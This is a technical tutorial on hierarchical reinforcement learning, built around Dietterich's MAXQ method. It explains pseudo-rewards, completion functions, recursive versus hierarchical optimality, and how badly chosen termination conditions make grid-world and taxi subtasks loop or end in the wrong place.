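# Hierarchical reinforcement learning: subtasks, pseudo-rewards and termination

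## Agents, rewards and subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training an agent on a long task by splitting it into subtasks. A high-level policy chooses which subtask to run next. A low-level policy then picks single actions until the subtask ends, and control returns to the high-level policy. Hierarchies can have more than two levels, since a subtask may have subtasks of its own, and the policies at all levels together form the hierarchical policy. Most of the definitions come from 1990s work on small grid worlds, where a table could hold a value for every state. One method from that period, MAXQ, matters more than the others for how subtasks end. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, treats a task as a hierarchy of subroutines and splits the value of the whole task into a sum of values for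 the parts.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s'|s,a)$, which is a number the agent receives for that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. The MDP's own reward is called the task reward, to distinguish it from any rewards that a designer adds inside subtasks.

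The agent aims to collect as much task reward as possible over time. In tasks that may run forever, the total could be infinite, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ times its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Tasks that are sure to end can use $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

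Two functions keep track of how well the agent can expect to do. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, is especially handy, because an agent that has it can act optimally by picking the action with the highest number in each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

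$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for this step, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. So an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states it might lead to.

Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience. It starts with an arbitrary table and, after each step, moves the entry for $(s,a)$ a fraction of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward just received. The table converges to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the fraction shrinks at a suitable rate.

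### Why long tasks are hard

Each of those updates carries information back only one step. Suppose the only reward lies at the end of a path of a hundred steps and the table starts at zero. The first time the agent reaches the end, only the entry for the last step changes. On the next success, the second-to-last entry can change, and so on. More generally, Dietterich writes that "flat" methods (those without a hierarchy) treat the state space as one huge search space, and the length of the paths through it determines how long learning takes.

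An agent may also have trouble finding the reward at all. If it wanders one step at a time, it explores everything near its start in great detail before it gets anywhere else. Dayan and Hinton noted in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* that a hierarchy can explore less evenly, because when a high level decides that the reward is probably in another region, the agent goes straight there.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, illustrate the first problem with a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where each move goes astray a third of the time. They computed values by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to all states at once. With single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most cells were still at zero. They then replaced the single moves with eight ready-made courses of action, each taking the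 agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. Two sweeps then gave accurate values for the whole grid.

That was a favourable case, as they acknowledge, because the goal was in a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway routines alone could not solve the task, so they had to add the single moves back. The combination still beat single moves alone by a wide margin. But they also cite work by Hauskrecht and colleagues in which extra courses of action slowed planning, so the gain depends on having the right subtasks.

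### Actions that last many steps

Once "walk to the north hallway" counts as an action, actions no longer all take the same time, and the MDP needs a small repair. The result is the semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). Here an action $a$ takes a random number of steps $N$, and the model gives the joint probability $P(s',N|s,a)$ of where the agent ends up and how long it takes to get there. The Bellman equation becomes

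$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma^N \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\middle|\, s,a\right]$$

where $r$ now stands for all the discounted reward that the agent collects on the way, and the average runs over $N$ as well as $s'$. The only other change is the exponent on $\gamma$. It matters because a slow subtask delays everything that comes after it: with $\gamma = 0.9$, whatever follows a three-step subtask keeps 73% of its worth, and whatever follows a ten-step subtask keeps 35%. With a plain $\gamma$ in that place, a long detour would look no worse than a short walk to the same spot.

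Q-learning works with subtasks almost unchanged. The agent picks a subtask, waits for it to end, adds up the rewards and makes one update with $\gamma^N$ in place of $\gamma$, where $N$ is the number of steps the subtask took. If $\gamma = 1$, the exponent makes no difference.

Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any MDP and any fixed set of such extended actions, an agent that chooses only among those actions and runs each one to its end faces a decision problem that is an SMDP. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because the convergence results for SMDPs then apply to a high-level policy without further work. In this formulation, however, the high-level policy cannot intervene between the start and end of a subtask.

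### The taxi task

Dietterich explains MAXQ with a toy problem that has become a standard example. A taxi drives about on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares: red, green, blue and yellow. In each episode the taxi starts on a random square, and a passenger waits at one of the marked squares and wants to go to one of them, both also random. The taxi has to drive to the passenger, pick the passenger up, drive to the destination and put the passenger down, and that ends the episode. (It has to go through the motions even when the passenger is already where they want to be.)

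The task has 500 states, the product of 25 squares for the taxi, 5 places for the passenger (the four marked squares and the taxi itself) and 4 destinations. The six actions (North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown) are deterministic. Every action brings a reward of −1. A successful delivery brings an additional +20, and an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger brings −10. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi where it is and brings the usual −1. Dietterich looks for the policy with the highest total reward per episode, so a delivery that takes ten actions scores +10.

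He splits the task into four subtasks:

| Subtask | What it can call | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Get, Put | the passenger is at the destination and out of the taxi |
| Get | Navigate(*t*), Pickup | the passenger is in the taxi |
| Put | Navigate(*t*), Putdown | the passenger is at the destination and out of the taxi |
| Navigate(*t*) | North, South, East, West | the taxi is at marked square *t* |

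Get calls Navigate with the passenger's square as *t*, and Put calls it with the destination. The agent therefore has to learn to drive to the red square only once for both subtasks. The split also lets each subtask ignore irrelevant information, which Dietterich calls state abstraction. The destination doesn't matter while the taxi is fetching the passenger. Navigate needs only the taxi's square and the target, not whether anyone is in the car, which leaves 100 combinations instead of 500 states.

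### Three ways to specify a subtask

Planning researchers were already using macro-actions in the early 1970s, but the main proposals for hierarchical reinforcement learning appeared between 1993 and 2000. The first was Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning, in which managers set tasks for sub-managers and reward them for obeying, whether or not the order was sensible. Hierarchies of abstract machines (HAM), by Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell, followed in 1998, the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh in 1999, and the journal version of MAXQ in 2000. Feudal learning has few direct users in its original form, and according to Dietterich its algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. MAXQ kept its practice of rewarding a subordinate by a local standard.

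The three later proposals differ in what the programmer has to supply. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate all three with the same small maze. The agent starts in the left-hand room, which has an upper and a lower door, and the goal is in the right-hand room. Each move gives a reward of −1.

An **option** is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on arriving in state $s$. In the maze, "exit by the upper door" can start anywhere in the left room, follows a fixed route to that door, and has $\beta = 0$ inside the room and $\beta = 1$ outside it. In Sutton and colleagues' example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it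 ends when the door is open. A single action is also an option, with $\beta = 1$ everywhere. An option that times out needs a wider definition, in which $\beta$ may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, because the current state alone does not show how long it has been running.

A hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM) leaves some of the policy open. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, build it from small machines with four kinds of internal state: an action state performs an action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state offers several ways to continue. Learning happens only at the choice states. In the two-door maze, a partial policy might allow only South in one square and either North or South in another, so the agent would have a choice to learn only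 in the second square. Parr and Russell tested HAMs in a maze of about 3,600 states, where a machine for walking down a hallway had to choose between backing off and following the wall when it reached an obstacle.

Their learner needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that flat Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. They point out that this 33-fold speed-up reflects the knowledge the programmer put in. Sources disagree about the long run. In their experiment flat Q-learning was still behind after 20 million iterations, whereas Dietterich's slides show results for Parr's maze with the remark that flat Q-learning ultimately finds the better policy. In principle, flat Q-learning should at least draw level given enough time, since a partial program can only remove policies from consideration and may remove the best one.

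**Termination conditions with pseudo-rewards.** MAXQ leaves the policy of a subtask entirely to learning, and the programmer describes what it means to be finished. Dietterich defines subtask $i$ as a triple $\langle T_i, A_i, \tilde{R}_i \rangle$:

- $T_i$ is the termination condition. It divides all states into active ones, in which the subtask can run, and terminal ones, in which it ends.
- $A_i$ is the set of things the subtask may do, which can be single actions or other subtasks (its children).
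- $\tilde{R}_i(s'|s,a)$ is the pseudo-reward, a number for each step from an active state $s$ to a terminal state $s'$. It expresses how desirable that ending is for this subtask.

The pseudo-reward affects only the training of the subtask's policy and does not count toward the score for the whole task. In the two-door maze, the subtask "exit by the nearest door" is active in the left room and ends outside it. The slides give both doorways a pseudo-reward of +10, and each move subtracts 1, so the shortest way out scores highest. To get "exit by the upper door" instead, the programmer would lower the pseudo-reward for the other doorway.

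In practice, Dietterich used two pseudo-reward values instead of tuning one for every terminal state. He added a goal condition $G_i$ that marks some terminal states as successes, which get a pseudo-reward of 0. All others get the same large penalty, for instance −100, so that a successful ending is always better. These values matter only when a subtask can end in more than one way. In the taxi task described above, each subtask ends only when it reaches its goal, so a pseudo-reward of zero everywhere is enough.

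The three forms overlap more than their definitions suggest. A learned MAXQ policy is an option, with $\beta = 0$ in the active states and $\beta = 1$ in the terminal ones. An option's policy also need not be fixed in advance. Sutton and colleagues show how to learn it by attaching a "terminal subgoal value" $g(s)$, effectively a pseudo-reward, to each state where the option may end. In their four-room grid, they gave the target hallway a value of 1 and the other exits a value of 0, and the learned values reliably approached the correct ones.

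The remaining difference is in the work the programmer has to do. Writing a complete policy is hard in any realistic problem, although it allows subtasks with no particular goal, such as "keep at this for a while". With a termination condition, the programmer doesn't have to write the policy but has to guess in advance how good each possible ending is relative to the others. Dietterich accepted this because, in his analysis, state abstraction needs subtasks defined this way. For example, Navigate can ignore the passenger only because it is defined solely by a place to reach. He also reports that it is easy to make mistakes in the termination and goal conditions, and that some of these mistakes make the agent loop forever.

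## How pseudo-rewards train a subtask

One ending of a subtask is better than another because of what the agent can do next, but nobody could train the subtask separately if its policy had to account for all of that. A pseudo-reward for each ending stands in for this unknown future. The learner adds it to the task reward collected during the subtask and looks for the policy with the highest expected total.

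The sizes of the pseudo-rewards therefore matter, as well as how they rank the endings. If each move gives a reward of −1 and one ending has a pseudo-reward 5 higher than another, the trained policy will take up to four extra moves to reach the better ending. With five extra moves, the two endings give the same total.

The resulting policy can still be wrong for the task as a whole. In Dietterich's example, the nearest shop is best for someone who needs only milk, but someone who also needs film should go to a more distant shop that sells both. He adds that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one terminal state.

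### Keeping pseudo-rewards out of the parent's estimates

MAXQ computes the value of calling child $a$ from subtask $i$ in state $s$ as a sum of two terms:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected task reward while $a$ runs. The completion function, $C(i,s,a)$, is the expected task reward from when $a$ returns until $i$ finishes. The value of $i$, $V(i,s)$, is in turn a term in the sum for $i$'s parent, and so on up to the root.

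Adding the pseudo-reward to $C$ would give subtask $i$ the right policy, but it would also include the pseudo-reward in $V(i,s)$, which the parent uses to calculate its own values. Suppose a subtask takes five moves on average, with a reward of −1 per move, and one time in ten it ends in a failure state with a pseudo-reward of −100. Its true value is −5, but the parent would use −15. The parent would then choose an alternative that always takes 12 moves, even if recovering from a failure took only two. The parent's completion function already includes those two moves, so the penalty should be left out of its calculation.

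Dietterich calls this contamination. In effect, it changes the rewards of the original task, so the agent learns a policy for the wrong task.

His algorithm, MAXQ-Q, avoids this by learning two completion functions for each subtask. $\tilde{C}$ includes the pseudo-reward, and the subtask uses it to choose actions. $C$ leaves the pseudo-reward out, and the parent uses it to estimate the subtask's value.

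### The two updates, line by line

Suppose subtask $i$ has called child $a$ in state $s$, and the child has returned in state $s'$ after $N$ steps. MAXQ-Q first finds the action that now looks best from inside the subtask:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\tilde{C}(i,s',a') + V(a',s')\right]$$

Next it updates the inside function, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\tilde{R}_i(s')$ is the pseudo-reward for ending in $s'$:

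$$\tilde{C}(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\left[\tilde{R}_i(s') + \tilde{C}(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

If the subtask continues from $s'$, the pseudo-reward is zero and the other two terms give the value of continuing with $a^*$. If $s'$ ends the subtask, nothing remains to be done, so only the pseudo-reward is left in the bracket. The update leaves out the reward earned while $a$ was running because $V(a,s)$ already accounts for it.

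Then comes the outside function:

$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\left[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\right]$$

The update for $C$ uses the same $a^*$, even when a different action would look better by task reward alone, and it leaves out the pseudo-reward. The parent needs an accurate estimate of the task reward the subtask will earn, which depends on the policy the subtask actually follows, even if pseudo-rewards have made that policy odd. So $\tilde{C}$ is learned as in Q-learning, by taking a maximum, while $C$ only evaluates the policy that this maximum produces. For example, when a subtask ends in failure with a pseudo-reward of −100, the bracket for $\tilde{C}$ contains −100 and the bracket for $C$ contains 0.

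Once learning has converged, each subtask picks the action with the highest $\tilde{C}(i,s,a) + V(a,s)$. It then returns the uncontaminated value $C(i,s,a) + V(a,s)$ of that action to its parent.

To learn faster, MAXQ-Q applies both updates to every state the child passed through, not only the one where it started. This is valid because the child's policy depends only on the current state, so a child started partway along would have behaved the same way from there. The algorithm works backwards from the state where the child ended, with $N = 1$ for the last state before it, $N = 2$ for the one before that, and so on.

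Anyone who implements MAXQ-Q from the published pseudo-code should watch for two apparent misprints. The journal version has $V(a^*,s)$ in the update of $\tilde{C}$, where the surrounding lines require $V(a^*,s')$. The preprint of Dietterich has the same slip, and it also counts $N$ down from the length of the run while going through the states from last to first. The state next to the ending would then get the heaviest discount instead of the lightest. (With $\gamma = 1$ the second slip makes no difference.)

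### What the algorithm converges to

Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal for its own decision problem. That problem consists of the subtask's active states, the children it can call and their learned policies, and the sum of task reward and pseudo-reward. It excludes anything that happens after the subtask ends.

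The theorem requires the same conditions as Q-learning, including learning rates that shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Rewards must also be bounded, and in the long run the agent must settle on the action it estimates to be best.

The subtask's policy must also break ties between equally good actions in a fixed order. If a robot stands equally far from two doors, both may be equally good endings for the subtask "leave the room", while one of them is much better for the rest of the task. How the subtask breaks the tie therefore changes the problem its parent faces. The fixed order makes the final policy unique, though not necessarily good. Dietterich advises designing the pseudo-rewards so that all the best policies for a subtask are equally useful to the parent.

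The proof works upwards from single actions, whose average rewards the agent can estimate directly. A subtask one level up would face an ordinary learning problem if its children's policies were fixed, but the children are learning too, so its early experience of which states they end in is misleading. Dietterich shows that this error shrinks to zero as the children's policies converge, and that the parent's values then converge as well. The higher levels can therefore start learning before the lower ones finish.

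For tasks without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every fixed policy has some chance of reaching the end of the task from any state. Taken literally, this excludes the taxi task described earlier, because a taxi that always drives north never delivers a passenger. Dietterich believed he could relax the condition but had not checked this formally.

Hierarchical optimality is a stronger standard. A hierarchically optimal policy collects the most task reward of any policy the hierarchy allows, so a subtask may do worse by its own measure if that increases the total task reward. A policy can meet either standard without meeting the other.

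### The two-door maze

The two-door maze introduced earlier, where each move gives a reward of −1, shows the difference. The robot's root task calls two subtasks, Exit for the left-hand room and GotoGoal for the right-hand room. Exit ends when the robot reaches the square just beyond either door. The goal is two moves from the upper of these squares and six from the lower.

Let $d_U$ and $d_L$ be the number of moves from the robot's position to the upper and lower squares. With a pseudo-reward of 0 for both endings, Exit compares $-d_U$ with $-d_L$ and takes the nearer door. Now set the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the true values of the two squares. The robot then takes the upper door whenever

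$$d_U + 2 < d_L + 6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d_U - d_L < 4.$$

So it goes to the upper door if that door is nearer, equally near, or less than four moves farther away. For a robot five moves from the upper square and three from the lower one, the sums are:

| Pseudo-rewards (upper, lower) | Score for upper door | Score for lower door | Door taken | Total moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
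| 0, 0 | −5 | −3 | lower | 9 |
| −2, −6 | −7 | −9 | upper | 7 |

With equal pseudo-rewards, the nearest-door policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. In Dietterich's maze a policy that always leaves by the upper door is hierarchically optimal, but by Exit's own measure it takes needless detours, so it isn't recursively optimal. With −2 and −6 the conflict disappears, and the recursively optimal policy is also the best possible policy for the maze. (The preprint adds the proviso that all single actions must be available inside the subtask, which they are here.)

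Only the gap of 4 affects the choice of door, so 0 and −4 would have worked equally well without discounting.

In the example, the route through the upper door scores −7 inside Exit, which is −5 for the five moves plus the pseudo-reward of −2. With a single completion function, Exit would return this −7 to the root. The root would then add its own estimate of −2 for getting from the door to the goal, and the total of −9 would count the last two moves twice. Exit instead returns −5, without the pseudo-reward, so the root gets the correct total of −7.

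### Finding the right numbers

In the maze, the right pseudo-rewards are easy to find because a person can count the moves. In general, the designer's guesses have to match the value of the best overall policy in every ending state, which comes close to solving the task by hand. Dietterich shows that with bad guesses, the recursively optimal policy can be arbitrarily worse than the hierarchically optimal one.

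A designer unsure which door to favour can define copies of the subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards. One copy could favour the upper door and another the lower door, and the root would learn which to call. Each copy adds another subtask to train and another choice for the parent, so this suits only a handful of alternatives.

A method published by Dean and Lin in 1995 corrects the guesses automatically. As Dietterich describes it, the algorithm starts with any guesses for the values of the ending states and solves all the subtasks. It then computes what the ending states are worth under that solution, replaces the guesses with these values, and solves all the subtasks again. In the two-door maze, one correction is enough. In the first round, the robot leaves by the nearer door, but the algorithm still finds the correct values of −2 and −6 for the right-hand room because the best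 route there doesn't depend on how the robot came in. In a longer chain of rooms, changing one policy can change the values elsewhere, so the algorithm may need more rounds.

Dean and Lin proved that the process converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, provided the subtasks don't ignore any part of the state. But solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the original task without a hierarchy. Parr proposed instead preparing a set of pseudo-reward functions for each subtask, so that some combination yields a policy as close as desired to the hierarchically optimal one. This requires solving a series of linear programs that take more computation as the number of states in the subtask grows, and Dietterich considers the method computationally demanding.

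Dietterich's own suggestion is to make the corrections during learning. Whenever subtask $j$, called by subtask $i$, ends in state $s'$, the agent would set

$$\tilde{R}_j(s') \leftarrow \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(i,s',a')$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the parent's value computed with $\tilde{C}$. The pseudo-reward for an ending thus becomes the parent's current estimate of what that ending is worth. Since $\tilde{Q}$ includes the parent's own pseudo-rewards, information from higher up would also work its way down, one level at a time.

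If the subtask ignores part of the state, several real states share one pseudo-reward. The update then becomes a running average:

$$\tilde{R}_j(x') \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{R}_j(x') + \alpha \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(i,s',a')$$

Here $x'$ is the part of $s'$ that the subtask can see. Dietterich expected this to converge to the best policy possible without the ignored information, but he proposed it as future work and gave no proof or experiment. He also expected it to learn more slowly than plain MAXQ-Q, though the slower learning might be worth it for a task the agent has to perform many times.

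The averaging can undo the benefit of the correction. Suppose the goal is near the upper door in half of the episodes and equally near the lower door in the other half, and Exit ignores the goal's location. Each door is then worth −2 half the time and −6 half the time. Both pseudo-rewards settle at about −4, and the robot goes back to taking the nearer door. No fixed pair of pseudo-rewards could do better in both halves, because the right door depends on where the goal is. Dietterich suggested checking how much the values averaged into each pseudo-reward vary. If they differ widely, the subtask is ignoring something important and needs a more detailed view of the state.

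### The price of context

HAMQ, Parr and Russell's learning algorithm for hierarchies of machines, does not use pseudo-rewards. It treats each combination of choice point, environment state and stack of running machines as one state in a single large SMDP. The value it learns for a move in the left-hand room therefore includes the rewards from the walk through the right-hand room. Parr proved that HAMQ converges to a hierarchically optimal policy.

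For this to work with a moving goal, however, the routine for leaving the left-hand room must take the goal's location into account. Otherwise, the learner can't store different values for the same door. Dietterich concludes that there is a direct trade-off, because information from outside a subtask improves its choices but also requires it to represent more of the state, and what the agent learns in one setting no longer carries over to others. Pseudo-rewards keep that information out of the subtask. A version of Exit with equal pseudo-rewards is imperfect for every goal location, but the agent has to learn it only once.

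In Dietterich's taxi task, MAXQ without state abstraction has to store 14,000 values, against 3,000 for flat Q-learning. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of the 14,000, and ignoring the passenger cuts that to 400. On Parr and Russell's maze, where subtasks could ignore almost nothing, MAXQ needed 52,043 values, while flat Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704 and HAMQ, by Parr's account, 4,300. MAXQ-Q still learned about ten times faster than flat Q-learning there, although Dietterich couldn't tell whether it had reached a recursively optimal policy. He favors subtasks that ignore their context, with exceptions where necessary, because he found the speed-up from state abstraction so large.

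Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that the choice between state abstraction and hierarchical optimality is less stark. They report substantial state abstraction without giving up hierarchical optimality, and their agents learned better policies faster on two variants of the taxi task. Their earlier paper, *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had described a language for partial agent programs, with learning algorithms that fill in the open choices.

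Their method adds a third term to the value of a choice $u$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,u) = Q_r(s,u) + Q_c(s,u) + Q_e(s,u)$$

The first two are, as in MAXQ, the reward while $u$ runs and the reward from then until the current subtask ends. $Q_e$ is the reward after the subtask has ended. For the robot in the table above, a first move towards the upper door scores $-1 - 4 - 2 = -7$, and one towards the lower door scores $-1 - 2 - 6 = -9$. So the agent learns from experience what the designer of a MAXQ hierarchy would have to supply as a pseudo-reward.

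The difficulty is that $Q_e$ covers everything that will ever happen after the subtask. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, point out that it tends to depend on most of the variables in the task, so the number of values to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables. They avoid storing it. Their agent learns $P_e(s'|s,u)$, the probability that the subtask will end in state $s'$ after choice $u$, and computes

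$$Q_e(s,u) = \sum_{s'} P_e(s'|s,u)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$ in the calling subtask and everything above it. The parent passes these values down each time it calls the child. In effect, the child receives fresh pseudo-rewards with every call, whereas a MAXQ programmer has to fix them in advance.

One experiment tested this with a taxi that repeatedly chooses between two passengers in a 6-by-6 grid. Passengers differ in generosity and destination, and the taxi starts each job where the last one ended. A recursively optimal learner found a slightly worse policy than two hierarchically optimal learners. It was too ready to drive generous passengers to remote places, because the subtask of serving a passenger counted the fare but not the long drive back. Between those two hierarchically optimal learners, the one that computed $Q_e$ from exit probabilities did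 slightly better than the one that learned it directly. The loss from ignoring context was small here, but it depends on the task, and this experiment used no state abstraction for either $Q_e$ or the exit probabilities.

State abstraction works because a term that is the same for every available choice can't affect which choice is best. Navigate always ends with the taxi on its target square, so the value of being there is the same for every route and the agent doesn't need to compute $Q_e$. This no longer holds if the taxi uses fuel, since the route then affects how much is left at the end. But the agent can still ignore a variable that matters to the future if the subtask can't influence it. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares but doesn't need to check the stock market before turning left.

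They tested this by adding traffic, which changed after each passenger regardless of what the taxi did and sometimes led to a toll. A learner that treated traffic as relevant had trouble learning which passenger was best to choose. A learner that ignored traffic learned as quickly as in the version without it. When traffic instead changed at every time step, a trip affected it only through how long the trip took. The agent could then learn separately how traffic changes over time and how long each trip takes, which again made learning much faster.

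The two-door maze with a moving goal shows a limit of this approach. Exit can't change where the goal is, but its exit probabilities still have to take the goal's location into account, so it isn't enough for the root to pass down the current values of the two doors. The probability that the robot ends up at the upper door after moving north depends on where it goes next, and under a good policy that depends on the goal. Marthi and colleagues describe the same problem with a taxi that will have to choose between a safe road and a fast one, depending on the traffic when it gets there. They saw no way to handle such cases exactly while keeping the exit probabilities compact, and proposed approximating them with a small number of typical policies, such as one for a taxi that will soon be in a hurry.

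## How pseudo-rewards make subtasks end in the wrong place or never end

In the two-door maze, equal pseudo-rewards send the robot through the nearer door, which adds a few moves at worst. Worse mistakes can make a subtask end somewhere that undoes the progress so far, or never end. Both are forms of unintended termination, and in both the agent is acting optimally for the rewards it is given. Dietterich writes of "undesired termination" bugs and describes two mazes in which a plausible definition goes wrong.

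### Back and forth between two rooms

The first is the two-door maze, changed so that the robot can also move west and so go back through a door. Suppose the designer defines GotoGoal, the subtask for the right-hand room, to succeed when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Dietterich considers this a very natural definition because it closely resembles the one for Exit. But it treats leaving by either door as equal to reaching the goal, so GotoGoal learns to head for whichever of the three is nearest.

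A robot that has just come in by the upper door is two moves from the goal and one move from the left-hand room. Leaving scores −1 and reaching the goal scores −2, so GotoGoal takes the robot back out. Exit then brings it in again, which also scores −1. Both subtasks succeed every time, and the robot moves back and forth through the doorway forever.

The root can't prevent this, because it can only call Exit in the left-hand room and GotoGoal in the right-hand one. Every policy available to it loops unless the agent starts in one of a few squares near the goal. More training doesn't help either. Dietterich's convergence theorem covers this hierarchy when the discount factor is below 1, and MAXQ-Q converges to the looping policy because each subtask's policy is already optimal for its own decision problem.

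GotoGoal has a policy only for the right-hand room, so its termination condition must end it when the robot leaves. The mistake is counting that ending as a success. Dietterich fixes this by making the goal condition true only at the goal itself. With his usual pseudo-reward of −100 for all other endings, leaving by the upper door scores −101 and reaching the goal still scores −2.

### A step backward in the corridor maze

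The second case comes from Dietterich's attempt to rebuild Parr and Russell's maze as a MAXQ hierarchy. The maze consists of 12-by-12 blocks, some intersections and others stretches of hallway, and the agent must get from the top left corner to the room at the bottom right. At the top level, the agent picks a compass direction and calls Go, which should take it along the hallway in that direction to the next intersection. Go first calls ExitInter to leave the current intersection and then ExitHall to get through the hallway.

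If ExitHall succeeds whenever the agent enters an intersection, ExitHall learns to step back into the one the agent has just left, and Go achieves nothing. That intersection is one step behind the agent when ExitHall begins, while the next may be about 40 steps ahead, by Dietterich's worst-case estimate.

Parr and Russell's version, built from abstract machines, did not have to specify that the intersection must be a different one. Their learning algorithm, HAMQ, also counts the reward after a subtask ends. Suppose the hallway takes $h$ steps to cross and the rest of the journey takes $D$ steps. Ignoring the maze's random slips, going forward scores roughly $-(h + D)$. Going back takes one step and returning to the same spot takes another, with the whole hallway still to cross, so the score is roughly $-(h + D + 2)$ and HAMQ learns that stepping back wastes two steps.

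In MAXQ, ExitHall compares only −1 with $-h$ and ignores the walk that remains after it ends. Because the subtask ignores context, its termination and goal conditions are also harder to write.

### Stricter conditions and inherited ones

Dietterich fixed the problem in the corridor maze by giving each of these subtasks a goal condition narrower than its termination condition. In the table, $d$ is the direction of travel and $r$ is the room the agent was in when the subtask was called.

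| Subtask | Ends when the agent | Succeeds only if the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go($d$, $r$) | enters the room at the far end of the hallway, or leaves the hallway some other way | reaches the intended intersection |
| ExitInter($d$, $r$) | leaves room $r$ | leaves it in direction $d$ |
| ExitHall($d$, $r$) | leaves the hallway for any intersection | enters the intended intersection in direction $d$ |

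The subtask needs the parameter $r$ because MAXQ subtasks have no memory of their own. Their conditions can refer only to the current state and the call's parameters, so "a different intersection from the one where I started" has no meaning unless the call includes the starting room as a parameter.

He also let subtasks inherit termination conditions. MAXQ normally keeps the running subtasks on a stack and, after each action, checks only whether the most recently called one has ended, so a child keeps running even if its parent's termination condition becomes true. In the maze, the lower-level subtask ToWall moves the agent in a straight line until there is a wall ahead. If the agent crosses from the intersection into the hallway while ToWall is running, the parent subtask, ExitInter, has finished. Without the inherited condition, ToWall would continue to the next wall.

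In this hierarchy, therefore, every subtask also ends when any of its ancestors' termination conditions is true. ToWall stops as soon as the agent leaves the intersection, and if that counts as a success for ExitInter, it counts as one for ToWall too. Dietterich did this for convenience, so that parents would not have to pass down all the information needed to define their children's termination conditions in full. It also gives the child some information about its parent's goal. But it probably makes subtasks less reusable, since ToWall now has different endings under ExitInter and ExitHall and may need a different policy for each.

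Inheritance can't correct a mistake in a parent task, so if ExitHall accepted the starting intersection as a success, its children would inherit that error. Dietterich used inheritance in only one of the hierarchies in his paper, and he concluded from the experiment that MAXQ requires much more care with goal conditions than the abstract machines do.

A time limit would be a simple way to stop a subtask from running forever, but plain MAXQ allows one only if the designer adds a counter to the state. An abstract machine, by contrast, can make five moves and stop, whatever the moves achieve. Dietterich faced this problem when replacing a machine that takes one step back and then five to the side. His subtask, Back, ends when the agent reaches a position at least one square back and three to the side, or when walls make that position unreachable. Without the second condition, an agent in a tight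 corner could not finish the subtask.

### How large the penalty should be

A fixed penalty for unsuccessful endings worked very well in all the problems Dietterich tried. The calculations below, which are not his, apply his definitions to invented numbers to show when a penalty is too small or too large.

Let each step give a reward of −1, without discounting. The goal is $n$ steps away, and a side exit with a penalty of $P$ is $m$ steps away. Reaching the goal scores $-n$ and leaving by the side exit scores $-(m + P)$, so the subtask ends in the wrong place whenever

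$$m + P < n.$$

With $m = 2$, $P = 10$ and $n = 15$, the side exit scores −12 and the goal −15, so the agent takes the side exit. To prevent this, $P$ has to exceed $n - m$ in every state where the subtask can run. A penalty of 100 is large enough in a small grid, but if a designer reuses it in a building where the goal can be 150 steps away and a side exit 10 steps away, the agent will take the side exit.

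The penalty also has less effect when success is uncertain. Suppose an attempt to reach the goal takes $n$ steps on average and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt brings the same penalty as the side exit. The attempt then scores $-n - (1-p)P$, which is better than the side exit only if

$$pP > n - m.$$

Suppose a subtask gives the agent a penalty of 100 for ending anywhere but the goal, and a penalty of 1 for each step. If the agent reaches the goal one time in ten when it tries, trying lowers its expected penalty for ending in the wrong place by only 10. The agent will therefore give up if trying takes more than ten extra steps.

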